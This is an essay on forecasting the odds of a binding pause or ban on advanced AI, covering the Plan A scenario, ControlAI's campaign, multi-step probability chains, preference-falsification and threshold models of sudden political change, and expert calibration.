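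The case for infeasibility therefore depended on Washington and on how little voters cared. The commenter thought hostility to AI was widespread but shallow. AI did not appear in Gallup's polling on the country's most important issues, and voters would punish politicians who damaged the economy to stop it. Changing that quickly might take a shock such as mass job losses. The commenter admitted to having no "rock solid case" and claimed only that a pause was probably infeasible at the time. They would impose one if they were dictator of the world, so their forecast did not come from disliking the idea.

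Sorting the players this way shows which news should change a forecast. Chatham House's statement that China cannot accept inspections describes a prisoner's dilemma that the parties cannot police, so a better way of checking compliance would raise the odds. President Trump's remark that the United States is winning a race sounds more like deadlock, which better inspections would do little to change.

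The two groups also disagree about which game governments would be playing. In the Plan A scenario, governments distrust each other and send inspectors, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Miotti and colleagues expect something closer to a stag hunt once governments understand the danger, since almost nobody wants to die and an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the winner too. They report that about half of the British lawmakers they briefed went on to support their campaign. But a lawmaker risks very little by signing, and Miotti and colleagues say that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages.

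Some readers of ControlAI's proposal thought that warnings could lead governments to pursue AI rather than restrict it. Elon Musk heard that AI was dangerous and helped to found OpenAI, and a government that came to see AI as a superweapon might likewise decide that it had to have one first. One ControlAI author replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever anyone tells them, while democratic governments spread decisions over many people and so tend towards caution. A critic answered that politicians' job is to get power. A few company founders are weak evidence about governments, but they do show that warnings can backfire, and ControlAI's estimate depends on such cases being rare.

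### Feasibility as success given an attempt

The remark about the electoral college raises the question of what counts as feasible, which political philosophers have tried to define. In 2007 Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of success if they tried. A person with no training could possibly take out an appendix without killing the patient, but it isn't feasible for them because an attempt would almost certainly fail.

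Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith developed the idea for politics in 2012. On their account, a claim about feasibility has to say who would act, what they would do, what result they want and in what circumstances. Logic and the laws of nature rule out some results. Economic, institutional and cultural obstacles only make success less likely, so measures that face them are feasible to different degrees, and people can sometimes remove the obstacles over time.

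This kind of feasibility is one of two factors in the probability that a forecaster wants:

P(adopted) = P(tried) × P(adopted | tried)

The last term is the probability that a measure is adopted if someone tries to adopt it. The formula holds for any measure that nobody can adopt without trying, including every treaty.

The factors can differ enormously. Members of Congress have proposed changing or abolishing the electoral college more than 700 times. The House of Representatives passed an amendment in 1969, and it died in the Senate. Another attempt is nearly certain, but its chance of success is tiny. Compare a joint announcement by the American and Chinese presidents of a 30-day halt to large training runs. They are unlikely to attempt it, but if both wanted to, they could probably manage. With invented figures for the next few years:

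| Measure | Chance of an attempt | Chance of adoption if tried | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the electoral college | 95 per cent | 1 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| A joint 30-day halt | 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |

An advocate of the halt would put all their effort into persuading two leaders to try. Many people are already trying to change the electoral college, so its opponents need to win over states that benefit from the present system.

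Two readers can accept every number in the second row and still disagree about whether the halt is "unrealistic", because one is judging by the 1 per cent chance that it happens and the other by the 50 per cent chance it would have if two people decided to try it. More evidence about AI or China could not settle this, since the readers already agree on the facts.

Much of the argument over Plan A follows this pattern. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists "Never gonna happen" among the objections and "Not with that attitude" among the stock replies to critics. The objection is about the last column, while the reply is about the chance of an attempt, which can fall when enough people call a measure hopeless.

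The scenario's argument is mostly about the chance of success if tried. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it assumes the American government does what the authors recommend. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only America is assumed to act wisely, while its rivals have to behave believably. In the story, China accepts because it shares the American worries and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A reader who found this convincing could put the chance of agreement, given a serious American attempt, at 50 per cent. To match the authors' overall estimate of 5 to 20 per cent, the same reader would have to put the chance of such an attempt at 10 to 40 per cent.

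#### Who has to try?

Critics of the definition say it leaves unclear who has to try. It is easy to tell whether a surgeon has attempted an operation, but harder to tell whether the United States has attempted a policy, because the president, Congress, federal agencies and AI companies may be working against each other. If any bill counts as an attempt to abolish the electoral college, attempts are almost certain and nearly always fail. If an attempt requires the leaders of both parties to push for it, there might be a 3 per cent chance of an attempt and a 30 per cent chance that it succeeds. The overall chance of abolition is about 1 per cent under either definition, but "feasibility" rises from 1 to 30 per cent under the second. Any estimate of the probability "if tried" should therefore state what counts as trying.

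ControlAI's estimate has this problem in a mild form. Its 10 per cent is the chance of success if a *campaign group* tries. The chance if the American and Chinese governments tried must be much higher, because the campaign is mostly meant to get them to try.

A second objection is that some people can't bring themselves to try. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a morbid horror of red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood. He would succeed if he chose to take one, but he is incapable of choosing to. Under the definition, taking a sweet is still feasible for him, which seems wrong. Similarly, it might be that any government that wanted a pause could easily carry one out, but that no electable government would ever want one.

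David Estlund takes the stricter view that people can be able to do something even if they are unwilling to do it. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside can't excuse himself by saying he is too selfish to do otherwise. Zofia Stemplowska suggests asking whether some incentive would get the person to try and succeed. The commenter's point about deadlock was similar, since governments that prefer to race would need some other reason to negotiate.

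These disputes matter more for assigning blame than for forecasting, since a forecaster can record the unwillingness as a low P(tried), whatever its cause. The timing of attempts does affect the forecast, because governments tend to attempt difficult treaties after a crisis or once a deal is already close. Suppose attempts made in those conditions succeed half the time, but the same proposal, made in a quiet year by a president whom campaigners had pushed into it, might have a 5 per cent chance. The 50 per cent figure belongs in the formula because it describes the attempts that are likely to happen. A campaign that hopes to cause an extra attempt should use 5 per cent instead, or it will greatly overestimate its own effect.

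### Six steps at 60 per cent

With no record of similar treaties to count, many people break an event into steps, give each a probability and multiply. Miotti and colleagues list six barriers that they considered:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its assumptions about costs hold, such as how many people an advert reaches per dollar.
3. Its approach works at $50 million a year, and donors keep paying if one year isn't enough.
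4. The danger becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively.
6. The major powers join, or the coalition can deter those that don't.

They publish no probability for any of the six steps. If each step had a 60 per cent chance and the steps were independent, the chance of passing them all would be 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent. Many people would call that unrealistic, even though each step is more likely than not to be passed.

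Chains like this have a poor reputation among forecasters, partly because of a prediction from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination the following year, but the method's faults would have made the estimate too low even if he had lost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, named the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

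The main fault is failing to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People tend to judge each stage by what they know today, but a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and won early primaries is obviously popular, and has a far better chance at the next stage than he appeared to have at the start.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the public and governments are receptive to a ban on superintelligence. Each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance of success if they are receptive and a 40 per cent chance if they aren't. Before any outcomes are known, each step therefore has a 60 per cent chance. But each success is evidence that the public and governments are receptive, which raises the chance that the next step succeeds.

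| Step | Chance viewed from today | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 60 | 67 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 72 | 29 |
| 4 | 60 | 76 | 22 |
| 5 | 60 | 78 | 17 |
| 6 | 60 | 79 | 13 |

That one correction raises the estimate from 4.7 per cent to 13 per cent. Averaging the two cases directly gives the same figure: 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.13.

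For ControlAI's own list, 13 per cent is probably too generous a correction. The fourth and sixth barriers are closely linked, since an American public that ranked the danger among its top concerns would press its government to negotiate. But a good internal culture at a campaign group is almost no evidence that China will join a treaty.

A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. The list describes a ban brought about by ControlAI's campaign, but a ban could also follow a disaster or come from a president acting independently of the group. The published Plan A has a similar gap. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regretted a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks domestic regulation may be easier to pass, and that China would be more likely to agree once the United States had a good version in force. If a separate route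 had a 3 per cent chance and didn't overlap with the first, it would raise the total probability from 4.7 to 7.7 per cent.

The number of steps is also arbitrary, since anyone can split six steps into twelve. If each original step had a 60 per cent chance, each half should have about 77 per cent, which leaves the overall probability unchanged. But people asked about twelve plausible obstacles may well say "60 per cent" for each, which lowers the overall probability to 0.2 per cent. One of ControlAI's authors said in the comments that he had started a chain like this but abandoned it because he noticed he could make the result as low as he liked by adding barriers. He relied on his intuition instead, though the exercise had lowered his figure a little.

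A chain can also give too high a figure if it omits a barrier. ControlAI's list has no separate step for the resistance of AI companies. Alexander points out another omission, which is that a deal has to last. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's account. An estimate for a ban that survives ten years therefore needs a step for whether the ban lasts after it is signed.

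### Why 30 per cent and not 3?

In the original title of its LessWrong proposal, ControlAI promised a 10 per cent chance of a ban, and several readers objected. One thought the authors were enormously overestimating their chances and asked for a forecasting record that would justify trusting them. Another asked why the chance with $500 million was 30 per cent rather than 3, 0.3 or 0.003, since nothing in the text supported any of these figures. The authors changed the title.

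The challenge is a fair one, and the six barriers show how hard it is to meet. If all six are equally difficult, these are the chances each would need:

| Overall chance | Chance at each barrier, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 0.3 per cent | 38 per cent |

A tenfold disagreement about the total, 30 versus 3 per cent, can result from disagreeing about whether a typical barrier has an 82 or a 56 per cent chance of being overcome. Few people could tell by introspection which of those two figures matches their beliefs about the future politics of a treaty.

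Defenders of the estimate argued that people on that forum routinely use gut-level probabilities. They added that success in prediction markets may have little to do with running a campaign, and that demanding it would favour people who already have status in one small community. The first critic replied that any record would do, such as annual reports showing that the group had accurately forecast its costs and results. One author explained that two of them had guessed separately, and that both had come close to 10 and 30 per cent. He also argued that public opinion is so chaotic that even a more elaborate model would depend on guesswork.

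He is right. The previous section's estimate for the American bill depended mostly on a guess about what Congress would do after a crisis. But the two authors' agreement is weak support. They work on the same campaign, know the same facts and have the same reasons for hope, so they would probably make the same mistake.

The best argument for publishing the number is that it gave critics something definite to attack. The proposal also uses the phrase "We have a fighting chance", which would have drawn no such objection. A sceptic can compare the 10 per cent with an outside estimate, based on counts of bills and past halts, that gave a law like the Sanders–Casar ban roughly a 0.7 per cent chance by January 2029, with a range of 0.1 to 3 per cent. An international ban could come about without that law, and "the next few years" may run past 2029. Even so, the campaign or the extra time would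 have to raise the chance about fourteenfold to reach 10 per cent, and most of the proposal's supporting evidence concerns the early barriers. The campaigners have briefed 18 members of Congress with about one member of staff, and 89 Canadian lawmakers with another, which is decent evidence that they can get meetings but little evidence of what a government will give up.

Their argument that victory would be cheap is more debatable. They think that hardly anyone will campaign for extinction, whereas American campaigns over abortion and marijuana have cost hundreds of millions of dollars because two sides were trying to outspend each other. But opponents of a ban can say that the danger is exaggerated or that China will cheat, and the companies that would lose most from a ban have far more than $500 million to spend on saying so.

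Some of ControlAI's other predictions are easier to check. With $50 million, it expects to grow from 180,000 to 2 million supporters within a year, and thinks it could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. If it got the money and reached those targets, its judgement on the first three barriers would deserve more trust. The fourth can be checked against opinion polls. Only the last two would still depend almost entirely on intuition.

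### What "5 to 20 per cent" can mean

The figure for Plan A is a range, but it is unclear from the summary what kind. There are several possibilities, and they require different responses.

A range may reflect disagreement between people. The 3 to 15 per cent that Hamamoto reports is an example, since each end is one person's estimate. Kokotajlo's original 15 per cent would make him one of the most optimistic of the five, and his revised 18 per cent would put him above the top of the range. Anyone acting on those figures should ask why the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of five before averaging them.

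The range may also cover more than one event. For "Plan A or something like it", 5 per cent could be the probability of the plan as written, and 20 per cent the probability of any verified slowdown that the United States and China agree on. The range would then combine estimates for two events rather than express uncertainty about one. This looser wording might explain why both ends of the 80,000 Hours range are higher than Hamamoto's. The Hugging Face incident, which happened between the scenario's release and the interview, might also explain the difference.

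If the range is one person's estimate for one event, it may mean that the person can't be more precise. They would bet on Plan A at odds that imply less than 5 per cent and against it at odds that imply more than 20, but have no firm view in between. They may still need a single number to make a decision. They could use the midpoint, 12.5 per cent, or, if they think in ratios, 10 per cent, which is twice the low end and half the high end. The difference rarely matters, but it would for a campaign that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 11 per cent.

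Or the ends may be forecasts for different futures. Suppose the chance of Plan A will be 20 per cent if there is another serious AI incident in the next year, and 5 per cent if there isn't. If the chance of an incident is one in three, today's probability is

1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 5 = 10 per cent.

Somebody with those beliefs should say "10 per cent" now and expect to change it.

The two governments will either make the Plan A deal or not, and neither outcome would reveal a true percentage to compare with the range. Readers often take such a range for a margin of error, like an opinion poll's. But a poll estimates the share of voters who hold some view, and a full count could show that the true share was 11 per cent.

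## Why very small probabilities are hard to assign to social outcomes: Eastern Europe in 1989

A forecaster who gives a treaty a 5 per cent chance expects one such treaty in twenty to happen. Justifying a 0.05 per cent chance, or one in 2,000, takes far more knowledge of how governments and the public behave. Even people close to events did not foresee the collapse of communist rule across Eastern Europe in 1989.

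Czechoslovak police arrested the dissident writer Václav Havel on 27 October 1989, and he did not know whether they would hold him for two days or two years. A month later, a friend told him he would probably be proposed for president, and Havel thought it was a joke. Parliament unanimously elected him president on 29 December. The blog post *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* reprints the February 1990 speech in which Havel told this story to the US Congress.

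Outsiders had done little better. Baker, a writer whose job in Vienna was to anticipate events like the collapse of communism, recalls that almost nobody saw the revolutions coming. Pollsters had been asking West Germans since 1951 whether they expected a united Germany "in the foreseeable future". According to *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, 7 per cent answered "absolutely" or "probably" in 1983. By 1989, with reforms under way in Poland and the Soviet Union, people had noticed that something was changing, but still only 23 per cent gave one of those answers, and another 44 per cent were unsure. Germany reunited in October 1990, less than two years later.

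### How hidden opinions produce sudden change

The economist Timur Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, attributes the surprise to the gap between what people believe and what they say in public. East Europeans who despised their governments hid their views, which he calls preference falsification. They misled one another about the chances of an uprising because each saw a country full of apparent supporters.

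*Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) set out the theory in April of that year, months before the Berlin Wall fell. Its evidence came from France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1979. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

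In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and must support one side in public. Supporting a side brings a reputational benefit, which grows with the share of people who already support that side, and an integrity benefit, which is greater the closer the side is to the person's real view. When choosing a side, people ignore the benefits of living under a new regime, because one person's support has almost no effect on whether the old one falls.

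In a simple numerical version, S is the share of people expected to side with the opposition. Supporting the opposition is worth S + x, and supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). A person switches to the opposition when the first sum is larger, which happens when

S > 1 − x.

Someone with x = 0.8 therefore supports the government in public until more than 20 per cent of people openly oppose it. If opposing it carries a penalty k, such as the loss of a job, the condition becomes S > 1 − x + k/2. With k = 0.4, the same person waits until more than 40 per cent openly oppose it.

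If everyone in a country had x = 0.8, the government would lose a secret ballot overwhelmingly, but nobody would protest in the street because nobody would go first. A small drop in the penalty for protesting would lower everyone's x at once without changing anyone's private opinion. According to Shelli Gimelstein's summary (2013) of the 1991 article, Kuran thinks something like this happened under glasnost, the Soviet policy of greater openness. Successful protests in one country then encouraged people in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before. A forecaster compiling a base rate should therefore not count Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania as six independent surprises.

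Historians disagree about how much the crowds mattered. Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishments brought down their own system and that, except in Poland, the opposition's role is largely fiction. A review in the New York Review of Books, which finds his argument overdone, quotes his description of East Germany as "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". But a bank run is also a cascade, in which people act because others are acting. If Kotkin is right, officials' hidden opinions mattered most, and a forecaster in 1989 would have learned little even from a secret poll of the public.

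### Two crowds that look the same

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier studied groups whose members have different thresholds, meaning the number of others who must act before a person joins in, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

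If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The effect also appears without such a tidy list of thresholds. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Past that point, the number jumps to nearly 100.

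Someone who knew every threshold would put the chance of a full riot near 100 per cent for the first crowd and near zero for the second. A forecaster who can only watch the crowds can't tell them apart, so they have to give both the same probability, averaged over all crowds that look like these. If one quiet crowd in fifty is ready to riot, that probability is 2 per cent. It is 0.01 per cent only if one in 10,000 is ready. A forecaster can't establish a rate that low by watching a single quiet crowd, however long they watch, but could with a record of many thousands of crowds.

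The example exaggerates how fragile a cascade is, because nobody in it ever acts on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities. In their version, a person with threshold T acts with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where L is the percentage of the crowd already acting and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining a lone rioter. The second crowd has two such people, and others with slightly higher thresholds may join as well, so the missing person hardly matters. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness of this kind removed most of the unpredictability.

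It can also set off a cascade that nobody was ready to start. If everyone had a threshold of 20, nobody in a crowd following Granovetter's rule would ever act. With m = 0.2, about four people in 100 would be acting at any time, and if ten happened to act at once, the rest would probably follow. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may explain surprises like the Arab Spring. Their result makes crowds more predictable for someone who knows roughly what the thresholds are, but it helps much less when people are hiding them.

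### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone may have a good argument for a tiny probability, but must still allow for a flaw in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument yields only the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

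P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a critic argues that a binding pause has a 0.01 per cent chance because no government will restrain an industry that gives it an edge over its rivals. If the argument is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and a pause has a 5 per cent chance if it isn't, the total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0026,

or about 0.26 per cent, some 26 times the critic's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so better evidence for the 0.01 would barely change the answer.

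The total depends heavily on the other two inputs:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if a pause otherwise has a 0.5 per cent chance | Total if it otherwise has a 5 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.015 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 0.035 per cent | 0.26 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 1 per cent |

Ord and colleagues had physical catastrophes in mind, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If a report puts such a risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. They think the chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. According to one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny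 as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes between failures in an argument's general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. For the critic of a pause, the theory is that governments don't restrain industries they consider strategic. The model specifies which governments matter, what they believe about AI and how long they have to act. If the theory has a 98 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 97 per cent given the theory, and the calculations 99.9 per cent, the argument has about a 95 per cent chance of being sound. Those figures are generous for a claim about politics several years ahead.

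If an argument gives a probability of 0.01 per cent, allowing for errors in it should raise the figure, even though errors can go either way, because almost any other answer is higher. Allowing for errors should likewise lower very high figures, so a person who is "99.99 per cent sure" that there will be no pause should become less sure.

A better reply is that no argument is infallible, so the correction never ends. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments make the correction smaller. If two independent arguments each support a probability of 0.01 per cent, and each is 95 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent, and the total probability falls from 0.26 to about 0.02 per cent. Political arguments are seldom that independent. "Congress won't act" and "the companies won't stop" both depend partly on voters not caring much about AI, so a change in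 public opinion could defeat them together.

Applying the full correction formula to the earlier estimate for the Sanders–Casar bill would also double-count some of the risk of error. That estimate already includes an allowance for a crisis, which is one important way the figure for an ordinary Congress could be wrong.

### Quiet years and sudden jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a pattern in ordinary American policy a little like the one in Kuran's revolutions. Most policies hardly change for years, and then a few change a great deal in a short time. Civilian nuclear power was one of their main cases. The US government promoted it through the 1950s and 1960s with little opposition, but in the 1970s critics brought it before courts, regulators and the public, and its political support collapsed.

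They and their colleagues also compared yearly changes in dozens of categories of federal spending since the Second World War. A bell curve with the same overall spread would predict many moderate changes and almost no enormous ones. The actual changes included far more tiny ones, fewer moderate ones, and far more enormous ones than that.

Their explanation is that politicians can attend to only a few issues at once. They leave the rest to specialists in committees and agencies, who make small adjustments even when circumstances have changed a lot. Pressure for change builds until an issue gets general attention, and then policy changes sharply.

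Extrapolating from quiet years can therefore badly underestimate the chance of a large change. Suppose some measure of policy has a standard deviation of 3 per cent in ordinary years, but each year has a 4 per cent chance of a jump of at least 15 per cent. About two in three decades will contain no jump (0.96¹⁰ = 66 per cent). A forecaster who fits a bell curve to one of those decades will put the annual chance of a change that large at less than one in a million, when it is about 4 per cent.

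This only weakly supports any particular measure, because a jump can go in any direction. If AI policy had a 4 per cent chance of a large jump each year, and one jump in ten were a binding pause, the annual chance of a pause would be 0.4 per cent. That is thousands of times the bell-curve figure, but many people would still call it unrealistic.

### Claims that help to make themselves true

Unlike a physicist's forecast about a collider, a political forecast can affect the outcome, because people decide what to support partly by what they think can succeed.

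The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs as Gabe describe how this might work for a halt to AI. They report that many AI safety researchers, investors and politicians have told them, more or less, that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) would be great but is infeasible. These people therefore publicly support something milder, and avoid saying what they want in case others stop taking them seriously. Politicians then hear few calls for a halt and conclude that hardly any experts want one. Leahy and Gabe reply "YOU ARE the Overton window" to those who feel constrained by that window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.

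This is preference falsification among people who face embarrassment rather than prison. Leahy and Gabe go further and call it lying for personal gain. That claim drew most of the criticism in the comments on their essay. One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another wrote that successful social movements have had to compromise.

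The most damaging objection to their theory in the comments was that most of the people they accuse may not believe that all progress should stop, in which case their silence needs no explanation. Leahy and Gabe offer private conversations as evidence but don't count how many people said what. An anonymous survey could help settle this, because people hiding a view would be more likely to express it there than in public.

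If claims of infeasibility affect the outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a halt has a 1 per cent chance when influential people all say 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance when they all say 10 per cent. Either forecast would be correct if they all adopted it, so they can't choose between the two on accuracy alone. Most forecasters don't have this problem, since a forum commenter changes nothing by saying 1 per cent. The head of a leading AI company might change the outcome that way, and a president certainly could. An ordinary forecaster should treat what such people say as one of the causes of the outcome, and predict it like any other cause.

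### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down, but did not ask for a pause or an immediate slowdown.

Over the next two months, Amodei and Altman came out in favour of slowing down. People with at least as much power resisted, including Zuckerberg, Huang and President Trump, though all three objected to more than the petition had requested.

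The signatures could be the start of a cascade, though that is only one interpretation. Signing is risky for the first employee but fairly safe for the thousandth, and hesitant colleagues can see from each new name that they are not alone. If this interpretation is right, many employees had wanted a slowdown for years, and outsiders set the odds too low because they mistook silence for contentment.

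But there are simpler explanations. The employees may have changed their minds for the same reasons as Amodei, since they could see the same evidence. Signing may also have taken little courage, because any signatories from Anthropic were asking for something close to their employer's stated position.

A petition of 1,200 names is about what one would expect under any of these explanations, so it does little to support Kuran's over the others. Anonymous surveys from 2025 could provide stronger evidence. If employees had been hiding their views, the surveys should show much more support for a slowdown than employees expressed publicly at the time. The dates of the signatures would also help, because a cascade tends to start slowly and speed up as names accumulate, whereas a reaction to news should begin with a burst.

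The number of signatures can also overstate support. According to Gimelstein's summary, once the East European regimes began to fall, communist officials felt pressure to stop defending them. Similarly, in a company where most of a team has signed, some people may sign to avoid an awkward conversation. A forecaster who treats every signature as a firm commitment could then overestimate how many signers would still support a real slowdown once it hurt their own pay and projects.

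### The case against a floor

Never giving a social or political event less than a 1 per cent chance would be incoherent as a general rule, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If Congress could pass at most one of 200 different AI bills next year, giving each bill at least 1 per cent would make the total at least 200 per cent. Someone who believed those figures would be willing to pay $1 for a ticket that paid $100 if a particular bill passed. Buying a ticket for every bill would cost them $200 and return at most $100.

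A 1 per cent floor on probabilities also fails for short deadlines. An event with a constant 3 per cent chance each year has about a one in 12,000 chance of happening on any given day. Anyone who gave it a 1 per cent chance each day would expect it to happen within a few months.

Sceptics can also object to the choice of examples. Kuran studied revolutions that happened, which leaves out the unpopular governments that survived. Communist parties kept power in China, Cuba, Vietnam, Laos and North Korea after 1989. If a historian followed 100 authoritarian governments for 40 years and found ten surprise revolutions, the rate would be 10 in 4,000, or 0.25 per cent per government per year. A forecaster who had given each government a 0.25 per cent chance of falling to a revolution each year would have been well calibrated, even though all ten revolutions came as a shock.

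In threshold models, many riots fail to spread. Granovetter simulated his first crowd on the assumption that people pay more attention to friends than to strangers, and the most common result was a single rioter. He also calculated that if each crowd were instead a random sample from a city with the same mix of thresholds, about half of the crowds would produce one rioter or none.

People trying to bring about a change may be poor judges of its chances. According to the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, surveys from 1990 suggest that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Hindsight may have affected their answers, but optimists are also more likely to protest. The same selection probably affects campaigners who estimate the odds of their own measure.

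A 1 per cent threshold is still useful for deciding which estimates to recheck, provided the event is broad and the deadline is years away. "Some binding limit on AI training by 2035" covers hundreds of possible laws and treaties, so an estimate of 0.1 per cent needs a good explanation, though the same estimate for one specific bill might need very little.

### What can justify a figure below 1 per cent

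The most straightforward justification for a very small probability is a long record of failures. If an event had a 1 per cent chance each time, 300 failures in a row would occur about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A forecaster who finds 300 comparable attempts, all unsuccessful, can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. Congress has considered enough bills to provide records that long, but there have been far too few serious attempts at AI treaties. The past attempts must also resemble the next one, and they may no longer do so after a crisis or an election.

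Evidence about private opinion can help with the problem Kuran identified. If legislators opposed a measure as firmly in an anonymous survey as they did in public, a forecaster could worry less about hidden support. The survey would have to cover the people who can decide the matter, since the public may have little influence. Years without change, or a lack of open supporters, are much weaker evidence, because both are also common just before a cascade.

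The strongest justification for a very small probability is that the event would remain very improbable even if the main argument against it failed. In early December 2026, the Sanders–Casar bill had about a month left before it expired with the old Congress. The main argument against its passage was that the president and most of Congress did not want it. If a disaster had changed their minds, they would still have had very little time. Even the Patriot Act took longer than a month, and it didn't have to create a new cabinet department, as this bill did. The probability that the bill would pass if the main argument failed, which Ord and colleagues write as P(X | not A), was therefore also tiny, and a forecaster could defend a figure of one in several thousand.

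A pause by the end of 2028 is different because two years is long enough for a serious incident, a change of mind in Washington or Beijing, and a hurried agreement. A critic who puts the chance at 0.01 per cent because governments and companies are competing would have to show that a pause would still be that unlikely if competition eased.

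## Calibration: how often events given tiny odds have happened

Someone who gives a pause a 0.01 per cent chance may have a careful argument for that figure and still be a poor judge of small probabilities. Researchers can test such judgement by collecting many forecasts of unlikely events and counting how many of the events happened. These tests have found that experts who called political events impossible were wrong far too often, but that cheap contracts in prediction markets pay out less often than their prices imply.

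### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates over about twenty years from 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 per cent of the events the forecasters called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

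A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, gives the same 15 per cent, but for events with "little or no chance". The difference in wording matters because the experts answered on a coarse scale. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's 2005 book about the study.

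If the experts used whole numbers, one who believed an event had a 3 per cent chance had to write 0 or 1. Rounding can't explain the whole error, because even if every 0 stood for nearly 5 per cent, only about 5 per cent of those events should have happened. But if "nearly impossible" also covered ratings of 1, which stand for 10 per cent, the experts were only moderately overconfident. They never had to distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

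The figure also doesn't show that experts are too quick to dismiss change, since an expert could also give a 0 to the status quo. LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that the more doctrinaire experts predicted too much change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting policy changes.

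People can expect too much change overall and still dismiss too many particular changes. Suppose 100 proposed laws each have a 10 per cent chance of passing. An expert calls 70 of them impossible and gives the other 30 an even chance. The expert therefore expects 15 to pass, but only about 10 do, including about seven of the 70 the expert called impossible.

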